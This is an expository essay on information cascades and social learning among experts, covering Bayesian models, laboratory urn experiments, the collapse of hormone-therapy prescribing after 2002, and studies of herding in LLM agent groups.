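The requirement of unbounded beliefs is hard to meet when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose the right dose of a drug is one, two or three units, and each doctor has a measurement with normally distributed error. A doctor can be almost certain that the right dose is three units after a very high measurement, or one unit after a very low measurement, but no measurement can make her almost certain that it is two.

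Kartik, Lee, Liu and Rappoport show in *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* (2021) that the doctors can still learn if two conditions hold. The first is that some signals provide overwhelming evidence against all lower values and others against all higher ones. The second is that, as the true value rises, the preference between any two choices switches at most once. A doctor who thinks the crowd's dose is too high can then choose a lower one without knowing exactly which dose is right.

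*Herding with Multiple States* (Chen, 2026) describes investors whose preferences are not ordered in this way. They want to buy a share if it is underpriced, and also if it is overpriced, because they hope to ride the bubble, but not if the price is fair. If the errors in their signals are normally distributed, no signal can show convincingly that the price is fair, so investors may herd on buying when it is. Adding a third option, selling a small amount, restores learning because it separates investors who think the share is overpriced from those who think it is underpriced. Similarly, when people can reach the same verdict for opposite reasons, others may be unable to infer from it the evidence that would correct it.

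Chen also found that with three or more possible truths, the same evidence and preferences can lead to learning from some starting beliefs and herding from others. This disproves a conjecture by Kartik and his co-authors that the starting belief makes no difference as long as it rules nothing out. Chen's condition for learning from every starting belief is that signals can provide arbitrarily strong evidence against any choice that might be wrong. An observer can ask whether such evidence against a consensus could arise without knowing which opinion should replace it.

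When experts have different aims, observers can stop learning from their choices, even if there are only two possible truths. Suppose doctors are deciding whether to prescribe a drug that may be strong or weak. Those with severely ill patients prescribe it if they think it is strong, and those with mildly ill patients prescribe it if they think it is weak. An observer who does not know which patients each doctor has may reach a point where she expects the same share of prescriptions whether the drug is strong or weak. She then learns nothing from further choices, although the doctors still use their own evidence. Smith and Sørensen call this confounded learning and show that choices can remain split forever. A lasting division among experts is therefore weak evidence that the facts are finely balanced, especially if the experts were asked what to do rather than what is true.

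### When evidence costs something

In the binary model, if examining the evidence takes even a little effort, a whole run of agreement can rest on one signal. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that this effort eventually stops learning even if signals are unbounded. Mueller-Frank and Pai (2016) found that learning continues only if the effort can be arbitrarily close to zero for some people. Asking for detailed answers doesn't solve the problem, because someone who hasn't examined the evidence has nothing new to report.

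A public test might end a cascade if someone is willing to run it. *Two Motives for Verification in Information Cascades* (Cheredina and Lukyanov, 2026) models a setting where each person can pay for a test that sometimes proves a claim true but can never prove it false. People may pay because the result could improve their own choice, and because finding the proof could win them a prize or recognition.

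Suppose a correct choice is worth 1, the test costs 0.1, and it finds proof half the time if the claim is true. Without a prize, the test is worth running only for someone who thinks the claim has a probability between 20 and 60 percent. Below that range, proof is too unlikely, and above it, the result is too unlikely to change her choice. With a prize of 0.25 for finding proof, she runs the test between 16 and 65 percent, and again above 80 percent, where her chance of winning the prize justifies the cost even though the test will hardly affect her choice. Between 65 and 80 percent, neither reason is strong enough to justify the cost.

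Below 16 percent, nobody tests, so a field that has dismissed a true claim may never find the proof. Cheredina and Lukyanov show that if the cost of testing is always positive, people run only finitely many tests, and a failed test can move the public belief to a level where testing stops for good. A failed test can also raise the public belief, because if only people with favourable private signals would test, the decision to test may be stronger evidence for the claim than the failure is against it.

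### Small mistakes about other people

These results assume that people interpret one another correctly. In *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020) studied people who have different tastes and repeatedly observe samples of others' choices. If they know how tastes are distributed, they learn the truth. If they are even slightly mistaken about this, they may all become certain of the same answer, whatever the truth is. For example, experts who overestimate how readily their colleagues say yes see fewer yeses than they expected and take this as evidence for no. They then say yes less often themselves, which their colleagues take as further evidence for no.

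Other mistakes can help a group learn. Brandl and colleagues report a 2025 result by Arieli and co-authors about mildly condescending people, who slightly underestimate how informative others' signals are. They rely more on their own evidence and are more willing to break a herd, which can make learning efficient where correct beliefs would not. The effect of a mistake therefore depends on whether it keeps people using their own evidence or makes them misread everyone else's in the same direction.

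### What to ask about a real field

A wrong consensus has some chance of being corrected in a field where single results, such as a large trial or a proof, have overturned strong majorities before. It matters whether this has happened in both directions, because a field may be able to prove that something is dangerous but have no way to prove that it is safe. If even the best result makes specialists only a little more confident, a lone dissenter is unlikely to correct the majority.

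Weak evidence can still add up if experts publish probabilities that change when someone obtains new evidence. A long series of forecasts that all give the same round number may contain as little information as a list of signatures.

She should also find out whether anyone still reaches a conclusion before learning what the majority thinks. Research groups can supply new evidence late in the sequence if they fix their methods in advance and analyse their data without seeing others' results. Even new data don't supply such evidence if a group adjusts its analysis until it agrees with the accepted answer.

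Finally, anyone judging the field should ask who would gain by checking the accepted answer now, and when someone last put substantial money or effort into doing so. If funders and journals have no interest in another test, researchers will tend to stop testing once most of them agree. The field may then keep repeating an early mistake despite having excellent instruments, detailed forecasts and independent laboratories, because nobody has a reason to use them on that question.

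## Judging how easily a consensus would reverse

The effect of a new test on a consensus depends on how much evidence the consensus already rests on. In a cascade, that evidence doesn't grow as more people agree.

In the hospital example with 60 percent signals, the likelihood ratio in favour of the treatment is 1.71 whether two doctors or two thousand have said yes. Suppose a public report only as accurate as one doctor's records then comes out against the treatment. It divides the ratio by 1.5, leaving about 1.14. If the next doctor's own records favour the treatment, the ratio rises to 1.71 again and she says yes. If they count against it, the ratio falls to 0.76 and she says no. Her answer again depends on her own evidence, so the cascade has broken.

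If twenty doctors had each written down "yes" separately, the next doctor would have to see nineteen unfavourable reports before unfavourable records of her own left her undecided.

Bikhchandani and colleagues noted that, unlike a cascade, agreement based on fear of punishment or a desire to conform becomes harder to reverse with each person who joins.

### Breaking a cascade and reversing it

A broken cascade can re-form on the same side. After the contrary report breaks a yes cascade, one more yes from a doctor restores it, whereas a no cascade needs two noes in a row. If the treatment does not work, the panel goes on to reverse its answer only 47 percent of the time. The table shows how a single contrary report affects a yes cascade if the doctors know how accurate the report is.

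| Accuracy of the contrary report | Likelihood ratio for yes after the report | Chance of reversal if the treatment fails | Chance of reversal if it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 1.58 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 1.14 | 47% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 0.73 | 79% | 53% |
| 0.8 | 0.43 | 100% | 100% |

If the report's accuracy is below about 53 percent, the ratio stays above 1.5 and the next doctor still says yes whatever her records show. Between that and 72 percent, the doctors start using their records again. Above 72 percent, everyone switches to no at once without consulting their own records, which starts a new cascade based mostly on the report.

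Even a weak public report can help, because breaking a cascade lets experts act on their private evidence again. One report that is 60 percent accurate, whichever way it points, raises the panel's chance of settling on the right answer from 63 to 68 percent if it arrives after the cascade has begun. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of repeated reports on a sequence of a thousand people whose signals are 75 percent accurate. The chance of ending in the correct cascade rises from 81 percent with no reports to 86 percent with an average of one and 98 percent with an average of ten.

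Weak reports can do harm if they come too early. If a report slightly more accurate than the doctors' own records appears before anyone has spoken, all the doctors follow it, just as they would follow a slightly better-informed first speaker. Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore doubted that health authorities should rush out sketchy findings. Their example was oat bran, which became popular after early reports that it lowered cholesterol. A contrary study ended the fad, and a later one found oat bran moderately effective.

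### Newcomers and costs

A better-informed doctor who joins late can also end the cascade if her accuracy is higher than the public belief in the treatment, which is about 63 percent. If the others know how accurate her evidence is, her rejecting the treatment has the same effect as an equally accurate public report.

If her accuracy is 0.8 and she says yes, the likelihood ratio rises from 1.71 to about 6.9, and it would then take four contrary reports of accuracy 0.6 to break the cascade. A consensus that well-informed sceptics have examined and accepted is therefore harder to reverse than one that has only gained followers.

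Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that a newcomer who can see two separate groups that have settled on opposite answers, such as specialists in France and in Britain, may break one of the cascades if both groups can see what she does. She does not need better data of her own.

A change in costs can reverse what experts do without changing what they believe. Suppose a successful treatment is worth 1 and costs 0.5. In the yes cascade, a doctor with unfavourable records gives the treatment a 53 percent chance of working, and a doctor with favourable records gives it 72 percent, so both prescribe it. If the cost rises to 0.6, only doctors with favourable records prescribe it, and the cascade breaks. If it rises to 0.75, nobody does. When experts suddenly stop recommending something, an observer should check whether its price, or their risk of being sued, has changed.

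### When the truth may have changed

People may abandon a cascade because they suspect that the right answer has changed. In an example from the 1992 paper, a hundred people choose in turn, each with a signal that is 90 percent accurate. The right answer then has a 10 percent chance of being redrawn at random, and so a 5 percent chance of changing. The next person cannot tell whether it has changed, but the possibility is enough to make her follow her own signal. The group ends up reversing its choice more than 9 percent of the time, almost twice as often as the right answer changes, because nobody was very sure of the original choice.

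If each doctor's own evidence were right only 60 percent of the time, the same suspicion would not be enough. The chance that the answer had changed would have to exceed about 12 percent, because a doctor has less reason to trust such weak evidence over the crowd's.

Moscarini, Ottaviani and Smith (1998), in *Social learning in a changing world*, studied sequences in which the truth may flip after every choice, with a small probability ε. During a cascade nobody adds evidence, and the old evidence goes out of date, so the public belief drifts back towards one half. Eventually private signals matter again, even if no news arrives. The longest a cascade can last is about

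log[1 − 2p(1 − p)] / log(1 − 2ε)

people. If ε is 1 percent, this is 32 people when signals are 60 percent accurate, and nine when they are 90 percent accurate. If the truth changes often enough, cascades on a single answer do not start at all. With 60 percent signals, they need a flip probability below 24 percent.

The best treatment for an infection that keeps developing resistance changes over time, so opinions about it can become outdated in a way that opinions about whether a drug caused a particular death cannot. If experts agree on a changing question for much longer than one cascade could last, some of them must have checked their own evidence along the way and found that it fitted the consensus. This assumes they know the answer changes, since experts who treat the question as settled can stay in a cascade indefinitely.

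### How many people need to ignore the crowd

Some people rely on their own evidence whatever the majority thinks. Peres, Rácz and colleagues asked in *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) how common such people need to be for a group to escape wrong cascades. In their model, each person either follows only her own evidence or makes the best choice she can from everything she sees. Later people don't know which she did, only how likely each was.

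Suppose one person in twenty always ignores the crowd and follows their own signal, and signals are 60 percent accurate. The group eventually learns the truth, but these people are still wrong 40 percent of the time, so the overall error rate never falls below 2 percent. To lower it further, such people must become rarer as the sequence grows. If they become rare too quickly, though, a wrong cascade may continue after the last of them has acted.

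Peres and colleagues proved that the best balance is for the person in position t to ignore the crowd with probability c/t, where c is a constant. Her chance of choosing wrongly then falls in proportion to 1/t. When private signals are right 60 percent of the time, their formulas give about 99/t for the chance of ignoring the crowd and 40/t for the chance of error. The thousandth person would ignore the crowd about 10 percent of the time and be wrong about 4 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent and 0.4 percent for the ten-thousandth. When signals are right 80 percent of the time, the chances are about 10/t and 2/t.

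The method works because dissent is more common in a wrong cascade. If each person's private signal is right 60 percent of the time, 60 percent of those who ignore the crowd will disagree with a wrong consensus, and 40 percent will disagree with a correct one. Telling these rates apart takes many observations. The formulas describe very long sequences, and in this case they require each of the first 99 people to ignore the crowd. A panel of fifty would therefore do no better with them than by voting separately.

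Wrong cascades can also persist when people trust their own judgement a little too much. Peres and colleagues point out that in an earlier model by Bernardo and Welch, a wrong cascade could still last forever if overconfident people gave some weight to the crowd. The group was guaranteed to learn only if those people ignored the crowd completely.

### When length does make a consensus stronger

If private beliefs are unbounded, every yes adds some evidence, so a long run of yeses is harder to reverse than a short one. Suppose the doctors' private beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each yes adds 2 to the odds in favour of the treatment, which start at 1 to 1. The odds reach 5 to 1 after two yeses, 41 to 1 after twenty and 4,001 to 1 after two thousand. After twenty yeses, a contrary public report of accuracy 0.6 would lower the odds only to about 27 to 1.

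By the overturning principle, a no from another rational doctor who had heard the twenty yeses would have a much larger effect, lowering the odds that the treatment works to about 1 to 2. A long run of yeses protects the consensus by making such a no rare. After twenty yeses, the chance that the next doctor says no is about 1 in 21 if the treatment fails and 1 in 1,800 if it works.

An observer can look at how specialists responded to earlier contrary reports, since she usually cannot measure how strong private evidence gets. If a report no better than one expert's evidence made many of them waver, the consensus was probably close to reversing. If they ignored several good reports, either they had much more evidence for the consensus or they gave the majority opinion more weight than it deserved.

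Laboratory experiments make the second explanation credible. In *Fragility of Information Cascades* (Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues, 2010), well-informed participants saw a series of guesses by less informed ones. Those with private evidence against a cascade broke it only a third of the time, and only 15 percent of the time after five or more identical guesses. *Are Longer Cascades More Stable?* (Kübler and Weizsäcker, 2005) found in data from several laboratories that people were more willing to follow a larger crowd even when its extra members should have added no information. A real cascade may therefore be harder to break than the evidence behind it justifies.

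In the longer laboratory sequences that Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues ran for *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, however, cascades repeatedly collapsed and re-formed. Reversals from the wrong answer to the right one were more common than reversals from right to wrong.

### The fall in hormone therapy after 2002

A consensus can collapse suddenly without having been a cascade, even though cascades are fragile in theory. Hormone therapy for women after the menopause is an example. According to *National use of postmenopausal hormone therapy* (2004), American pharmacies filled 58 million prescriptions for it in 1995 and 90 million in 1999, and the number then held steady until June 2002. The growth reflected a widespread belief that the hormones were good for women's health.

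In July 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomised trial, reported that oestrogen combined with progestin increased the risk of cardiovascular disease, among other harms. Prescriptions for Prempro, the main combined product, were 66 percent lower in the first half of 2003 than a year earlier, and those for Premarin, which contains oestrogen alone, were 33 percent lower.

Doctors had relied partly on observational studies, as well as on one another. These studies had found less heart disease among women who took hormones. But these women tended to be better off, and differed in other ways that could have protected their hearts. This problem, called confounding, can affect many studies in the same direction, so adding more of them does not remove the error. A randomised trial avoids confounding by using chance to decide who gets the treatment.

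A doctor who had read every observational study could therefore have changed her mind as quickly as one who had copied her colleagues. Suppose the first thought the odds were 9 to 1 that the hormones were beneficial, while the second was in a cascade with odds of 1.71 to 1. A trial result fifty times as likely if the hormones were harmful than if they were beneficial would leave the first doctor 15 percent sure of a benefit and the second 3 percent sure. Both would stop prescribing them for that purpose. If the result were only 1.5 times as likely, the first doctor's odds would still be 6 to 1, but the second would start to consult her own evidence.

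Comparing the size of a reversal with the strength of the new evidence helps show how well founded the consensus was. A large reversal after a weak report suggests that the consensus rested on little evidence. After a strong trial, a reversal is to be expected whether the earlier evidence was strong or weak. The speed of the reversal does not help much in telling these cases apart, since a public result reaches all doctors at about the same time. A consensus can also collapse because people who had been hiding their doubts suddenly feel safe voicing them.

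The years before 2002 are more informative. A smaller randomised trial had reported in 1998 that hormones did not protect women who already had heart disease, yet prescriptions stayed at their peak for years. This is some evidence against a cascade, because a report of that quality should have broken one. It is not decisive, because doctors could reasonably think that the result did not apply to healthy women, and the experiments suggest that people stick to cascades for too long.

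The fall in oestrogen-only prescriptions may have been reasonable, even though the July 2002 results concerned combined therapy. The same kind of observational study had supported both treatments, so when the trial showed that such studies could mislead, doctors had some reason to doubt the evidence for oestrogen alone as well. *Changes in U.S. prescribing patterns of menopausal hormone therapy, 2001-2003* found that visits at which doctors prescribed oestrogen alone fell by 35 percent, against 44 percent for combined therapy, and that the difference was not significant after adjustment for other factors.

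The new caution has lasted. *Menopause Hormone Therapy Use Drops Sharply Across United States* (Thompson, 2026) reports that use among women aged 40 and over fell from 4.4 percent in 2007 to 1.7 percent in 2023. The lead researcher, Stephanie Faubion of the Mayo Clinic, says there is strong evidence that the therapy is safe and effective for many women. If doctors and patients were avoiding hormones only because others did, and were as rational as the model assumes, such strong evidence should have changed their behaviour. Either they do not know about the evidence, they find it less convincing than Faubion does, or something other than evidence, such as fear of blame, keeps use low.

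## Allowing for how people actually weigh others' choices

The counts so far assume that people weigh one another's choices correctly. Economists have tested this in the laboratory, mostly with variants of the experiment in Anderson and Holt's *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997).

### The urn experiment

Six participants sit where they cannot see one another's draws. The experimenter secretly throws a die to choose between two urns. Urn A holds two light balls and one dark, and urn B holds two dark and one light. She tips the chosen urn's balls into an unmarked container. The participants then take turns, in random order, to draw a ball in private, note its colour and put it back. Each guesses which urn the ball came from, and the others hear the guess but not the colour. After the sixth guess the experimenter reveals the urn and pays $2 for every correct guess. A session has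 fifteen rounds, each with a new throw of the die.

Each ball drawn points to the right urn two-thirds of the time, so it has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the first two people guess urn A based on their own draws, a third person who draws a dark ball, which points to urn B, still faces odds of 2 to 1 in favour of A. In 56 rounds the earlier guesses leaned far enough to one side to start a cascade, and cascades formed in 41 of them. Some were wrong because the first few draws had been misleading. In theory, one cascade in five will be wrong with balls of this accuracy if people follow their own draws when the evidence is evenly balanced.

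The participants may not have calculated any probabilities. Someone who counted her own draw with the visible guesses and chose the majority would have guessed the same way in most rounds, without noticing that some of the guesses were copies.

The basic result has held up. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and added a version that rewarded people for agreeing, as some official proceedings do. They also observed substantial cascades.

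### Costly draws, longer sequences and professional traders

In theory, if private evidence costs anything, only the first person should pay for it. Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004), in *Limited Depth of Reasoning and Failure of Cascade Formation in the Laboratory*, charged participants a small fee to see a draw that served as private evidence. Far more participants paid than the theory predicts, although they paid less often once a cascade was under way.

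To explain this, Kübler and Weizsäcker estimated how many steps of reasoning the participants took. It takes one step to see that an earlier guess reflects a draw, and another to see that the earlier guesser was also learning from the people before her. The participants' inferences became much noisier with each step, and few reasoned more than a few steps. They learned from earlier guesses but mostly failed to account for earlier guessers having done the same.

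Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, tested whether people had stopped using their own evidence. Each participant's signal was a number from a continuous range. Instead of making a guess after seeing her number, she named beforehand a cutoff above which she would choose A. A cutoff at either end of the range shows that she is in a cascade, because no number would change her choice. With any other cutoff, she is still using her signal. An interviewer could similarly ask an expert what result would have changed her vote.

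Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues saw cascades collapse and re-form in sequences of up to forty people. They explained the collapses with a model in which people make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would do more to reduce their chance of winning. Suppose two people in the urn experiment have guessed A. If the third person draws a light ball, she is 89 percent sure of A, and guessing B would lower her chance of winning by 78 percentage points. If she draws a dark ball, she is only 67 percent sure, and guessing B would lower it by 33 points. People with contrary draws therefore break cascades more often than people with supporting draws, so each break gives some information about what that person drew. Contrary draws are more common when the cascade is wrong, so wrong cascades break more often.

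Most participants in these experiments were students. Alevy, Haigh and List (2006), in *Information Cascades*, compared students with professionals from the floor of the Chicago Board of Trade. The traders entered fewer wrong cascades, and they used the evidence about equally well whether they stood to gain or to lose money. This is some reason to expect experts to do better than students, though the task, drawing balls from an urn, was outside the traders' own field.

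### How strong a case people need

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled data from 13 experiments to measure how readily people abandon their own evidence. He grouped decisions that shared the same experiment, earlier guesses and private draw, then counted how often the draw had pointed to the wrong answer. Suppose forty participants heard two guesses of A and drew a dark ball, which pointed to B, and the urn was A in 26 of those cases. Guessing against the draw would have been correct 65 percent of the time. The method does not assume that the earlier guessers were rational, because the count already reflects their mistakes.

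Someone who weighed the evidence correctly would go against her own draw as soon as the chance that it was wrong passed 50 percent. The average participant did so only when that chance reached about 68 percent. Participants followed others only 44 percent of the time when that was the better choice. Weizsäcker's 2008 working paper estimated that they earned 53 percent of the possible payoff in such cases, barely more than they would have earned by guessing at random.

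Going against one's own evidence seems to be difficult in itself. In one set of regressions in Weizsäcker's web appendix, participants whose draw conflicted with the majority made the better choice 14 to 20 percentage points less often than others with the same amount at stake.

In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on Weizsäcker's paper, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) argued that his method exaggerates the bias. The participants knew how accurate their draws were, but Weizsäcker in effect estimated the accuracy from the draws that happened to come up. In four versions of the experiments, his estimates implied that even the first guesser should have gone against her own draw, which cannot be right. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also applied the method to simulated players who interpreted the evidence correctly and made only random slips. These players appeared to hold out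 until the chance reached 56 or 66 percent, depending on how often they slipped.

They then repeated the analysis with the true accuracies, on a largely overlapping set of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people.

| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being wrong at which people abandon their own signal | 68% | 61% |
| Same threshold as odds | 2.1 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| How often people follow others when they should | 44% | 60% |

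When their own draw was the better guide, people followed it 92 percent of the time. They earned 87 percent of what the best choice would have paid when they should have followed others, and 93 percent when they should have followed their own draw. The 87 percent is not directly comparable with Weizsäcker's 53 percent, which seems to use a different baseline.

The lower threshold is the better estimate because it uses what the participants actually knew. Even that may not hold everywhere, since Ziegelmeyer and colleagues reported that the bias nearly disappeared in one experiment of their own with almost 20,000 decisions.

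### Why stubbornness helps later observers

Suppose each doctor on the hospital panel has records that are right 60 percent of the time, and goes against them only when the odds that they are wrong exceed 1.6 to 1. The first two doctors say yes. If the third doctor's records point to no, the odds in favour of the treatment are 1.5 to 1, which is below the threshold, so she says no. She is wrong 60 percent of the time in this position, but the others can tell from her answer what her records showed.

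A cascade on this panel begins only when one option leads by three, and the resulting agreement is right 77 percent of the time instead of 69 percent. The table gives the lead at which a cascade begins and the likelihood ratio of the resulting agreement. These values hold if the doctors know how stubborn their colleagues are and undecided doctors follow their own records.

| Signal accuracy | Rational doctors | Threshold of 1.6 to 1 | Threshold of 2 to 1 |
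|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | Lead of 2, ratio 1.5 | Lead of 4, ratio 2.2 | Lead of 5, ratio 2.7 |
| 0.6 | Lead of 2, ratio 2.25 | Lead of 3, ratio 3.4 | Lead of 3, ratio 3.4 |
| 0.7 | Lead of 2, ratio 5.4 | Lead of 2, ratio 5.4 | Lead of 2, ratio 5.4 |

Stubbornness delays a cascade most when each person's evidence is weak. If each doctor's evidence is right 70 percent of the time, two earlier yeses are enough to convince even a stubborn doctor, so the cascade starts as early as it would among rational doctors.

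### Naive herding

People can also give others' choices too much weight. *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) studies people who treat each earlier choice as if it reflected only that person's private signal, forgetting that the earlier people were watching others too. Kübler and Weizsäcker found that people tend to miss this step of reasoning.

Suppose each doctor states a probability instead of voting, which would prevent a cascade if they were all rational. A naive doctor adds her own evidence to all the earlier statements as though they were independent. If s is a doctor's private evidence in log-odds and a is the log-odds she states, the doctor in position k states

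a_k = s_k + a_1 + a_2 + … + a_(k−1)

The second doctor's statement includes the first doctor's evidence, so the third doctor counts that evidence twice. The fourth counts it four times and the fifth eight times. The twentieth counts it 262,144 times, but counts their own evidence only once.

Suppose the first two sets of records favour the treatment, the next four do not, and signals are 60 percent accurate. The six doctors state odds in favour of the treatment of about 1.5, 2.25, 2.25, 5, 26 and 657 to 1. The sixth doctor is 99.8 percent sure the treatment works, but she would have been 31 percent sure if she had combined the six signals correctly. The four doctors with unfavourable records each lowered their own estimate a little, but double counting raised the estimates by more overall.

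On a panel that votes yes or no, naive herding may affect how sure people are without changing their votes. After twenty yeses, one contrary public report is enough to make a rational doctor consult her own records again. A naive doctor thinks she has heard twenty separate judgements, so it takes many such reports to change her mind. This mistake would explain why laboratory participants trusted longer runs more.

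*Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker tested directly for naive herding. Participants chose in groups of four, with each group seeing the choices of all earlier groups first. If people state everything they know, each member of the second group includes the first group's evidence in her answer. Someone in the third group who adds up the second group's answers therefore counts the first group's evidence four times. To correct for this, she must subtract the first group's answers three times. Participants hardly ever subtracted anything, and on average they would have done much better by relying only on their own signals.

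According to Weizsäcker's appendix, the first few people in a unanimous sequence mostly stick to their own draws, while later ones learn fairly quickly to follow the earlier choices. A small majority may therefore have too little influence on the next speaker, and a large one too much.

### Imitation when the evidence is public

Agranov and colleagues tested whether people who can see all the evidence do better without seeing one another's choices. Groups of eight tried to work out whether an urn held mostly red or mostly green balls. Each person guessed once a round for twenty rounds and received a new draw after every guess. Each draw had a 60 percent chance of matching the majority colour. Participants earned $20 if their guess in a randomly chosen round was correct and $5 if it was wrong. Across all versions of the experiment, 606 people took part.

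In one version, participants saw everyone's draws. In another, they also saw everyone's earlier guesses. Participants who saw the guesses guessed right more often, even though the guesses contained no new evidence about the urn and could have encouraged people to double-count evidence or stop thinking for themselves. They relied on other people's guesses mainly when the numbers of red and green balls were close, and those with high and low scores on a short intelligence test did this to a similar extent.

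A likely explanation is that people make mistakes when adding up evidence, and other people's guesses help correct those mistakes. So even a judge who can read the evidence behind an expert majority should give the majority some weight if she might misread that evidence. The finding may depend on group size, because an earlier experiment with pairs found no significant benefit.

Agranov and colleagues also ran versions in which participants saw only their own draws. Here too, seeing other people's guesses improved accuracy. But groups of eight did no better than groups of four, although larger groups had done better when the draws were public. This fits a theoretical result that when people's evidence stays private, adding more people speeds up learning only to a limited extent.

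### Language models that see one another's choices

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments with 13 large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. Each agent was a copy of a model with its own invented background and musical taste. It saw the titles of 48 newly written songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

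For each model, 1,440 agents did this without seeing other agents' choices. Another sixteen groups of 720 agents acted in sequence, and each agent saw how many recommendations every song already had. Eight of these groups saw the titles in random order, and the other eight saw the most recommended songs first.

Showing the counts was enough to start runaway cascades. The recommendations moved about nine times as far from the isolated agents' choices as in a comparable experiment with people. For 12 of the 13 models, the first thirty agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to isolated agents did. Listing the most recommended songs first usually increased the divergence. The experiment tested only these two levels of influence, so it cannot show how little influence would start a runaway cascade.

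Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured a different kind of tipping point. They placed 1,000 copies of one small model in a simulated social network, and each copy decided whether to share a political post after being told how many of its contacts had shared it. On two of the three networks, the post reached at least half of the copies if enough of them had shared it at the start. The starting percentage needed ranged from 6 to 21 percent, depending on the post and the network.

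The agents responded to the number of sharers as well as to the proportion. An agent almost never shared a post that 2 of its 10 contacts had shared, but when 20 of its 100 contacts had shared it, the probability that the agent would too was between 20 and 94 percent, depending on the post. If human experts react the same way, fifty signatures could influence them more than five, even when the fifty come from a much larger profession.

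Neither study is good evidence about human experts. The agents chose songs and posts, with no correct answer and no reward for accuracy, and Baumann and Starnini told theirs to maximise engagement. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, whereas experts differ in training and experience. In the music experiment, people listened to the songs while the models read lyrics, and Hashemi and colleagues treat the comparison between them as qualitative. People's choices in that experiment moved back towards the songs' real appeal in 15 of 16 groups, but the models showed no consistent correction. More capable models also followed the crowd less, so these results may not hold for newer models.

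The studies are more relevant to someone who uses language models as a panel of judges. If each model sees the others' verdicts, a large majority may reflect only the first few verdicts.

### Adjusting the count

In theory, the count stops when one side leads by two. Real experts probably keep using their own evidence for longer, especially when it is weak, so a judge who thinks each signal is right about 60 percent of the time could keep counting until one side leads by three.

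Later answers also contain some information, because not everyone whose evidence conflicts with the majority goes along with it. The figures from Ziegelmeyer and colleagues give a rough idea of how much. If the first two doctors follow their own records and say yes, later doctors say yes 92 percent of the time when their records favour the treatment and 60 percent of the time when they don't. If each doctor's records point the right way 60 percent of the time, a later doctor says yes 79 percent of the time if the treatment works and 73 percent if it does not. Each later yes therefore multiplies the odds that the treatment works by about 1.09, and twenty yeses, including the first two, have a likelihood ratio of about 10.

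This figure is probably too high for a long run. If doctors from the sixth onwards broke the cascade only 15 percent of the time when their records pointed to no, like the well-informed participants in *Fragility of Information Cascades*, each of their yeses would multiply the odds by less than 1.02, and the ratio for all twenty would fall to about 3.7. A fair estimate is therefore between 3.7 and 10, compared with 2.25 for rational doctors in a cascade and 3,325 for twenty independent judgements.

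By the same calculation, a late no from an ordinary doctor divides the odds by about 1.3 at most. That is far less weight than the overturning principle would give it, because real people sometimes break with the majority on weak evidence.

These figures come from experiments in which everyone knew how accurate the signals were and in what order people had guessed. Experts usually know neither, so they may mistake copied opinions for independent ones more often than the participants did. A judge should be especially wary if experts grow more confident as a sequence goes on but none can point to new evidence. The judge can ask each expert how confident they were before hearing the others, and use that figure instead of their current one.

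## Telling a cascade from other causes of agreement

The estimate that twenty spoken yeses have a likelihood ratio between 3.7 and 10 assumes that later speakers were learning from earlier ones. The same answers can arise without any learning, and they may then be much stronger evidence or none. *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2001) sorts the causes of agreement into payoffs, reputation and learning from others. Bikhchandani and colleagues warn that most real cases involve several causes at once, so an observer can usually hope to identify only the main one.

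### The rival explanations

Experts may agree because they have all seen the same good evidence. If a large trial shows that a treatment halves deaths, doctors who read it will endorse the treatment whatever order they are asked in, and whether or not they hear one another's answers. Their agreement is justified, but nearly all the evidence for the treatment comes from the trial. Fifty endorsements show only that fifty readers found no serious flaw in it.

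A common shock influences many people at once. It may be evidence, like the 2002 trial result on hormone therapy, or something with no bearing on the truth, such as a court ruling that makes a drug legally risky to prescribe.

Experts sometimes agree because agreement itself is useful. A ward is safer if all its doctors prescribe the same drug, because the nurses need to learn only one set of doses, so a doctor who thinks another drug slightly better may still prescribe the usual one. The same motive can affect which evidence people look at. Froot, Scharfstein and Stein showed in *Herd on the Street* that traders who plan to sell soon may study whatever other traders are studying, even if it has nothing to do with what the shares are worth.

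People may also agree to protect their reputations, or hide their doubts under social pressure, which is called preference falsification.

Selection can produce agreement before anyone speaks. Suppose a specialty of two hundred doctors is evenly divided over whether a treatment works, and an organiser invites twelve who have published in favour of it. All twelve will say yes whether or not it works, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of one, which means it is not evidence either way. Selection need not be deliberate. If employers tend to dismiss dissenters, those who remain will agree more than the profession once did.

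Finally, people may agree because many of them consulted the same source, such as a textbook, a senior colleague or an AI model. Suppose each of twenty doctors is equally likely to ask the same AI model or rely on her own records. The model gives everyone who asks the same answer and is right 80 percent of the time, while each doctor's records are right 60 percent of the time. None of the doctors hears another's answer, and all twenty say yes.

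The twenty yeses almost certainly mean that the model said yes, and the model's yes has a likelihood ratio of 4. Given that advice, each doctor says yes 80 percent of the time if the treatment works and 70 percent if it does not, so each doctor's yes multiplies the ratio by 8/7, for a total of about 58. An observer who treated the doctors' answers as independent would calculate a ratio of about 23 million, because each doctor, taken alone, is right 70 percent of the time.

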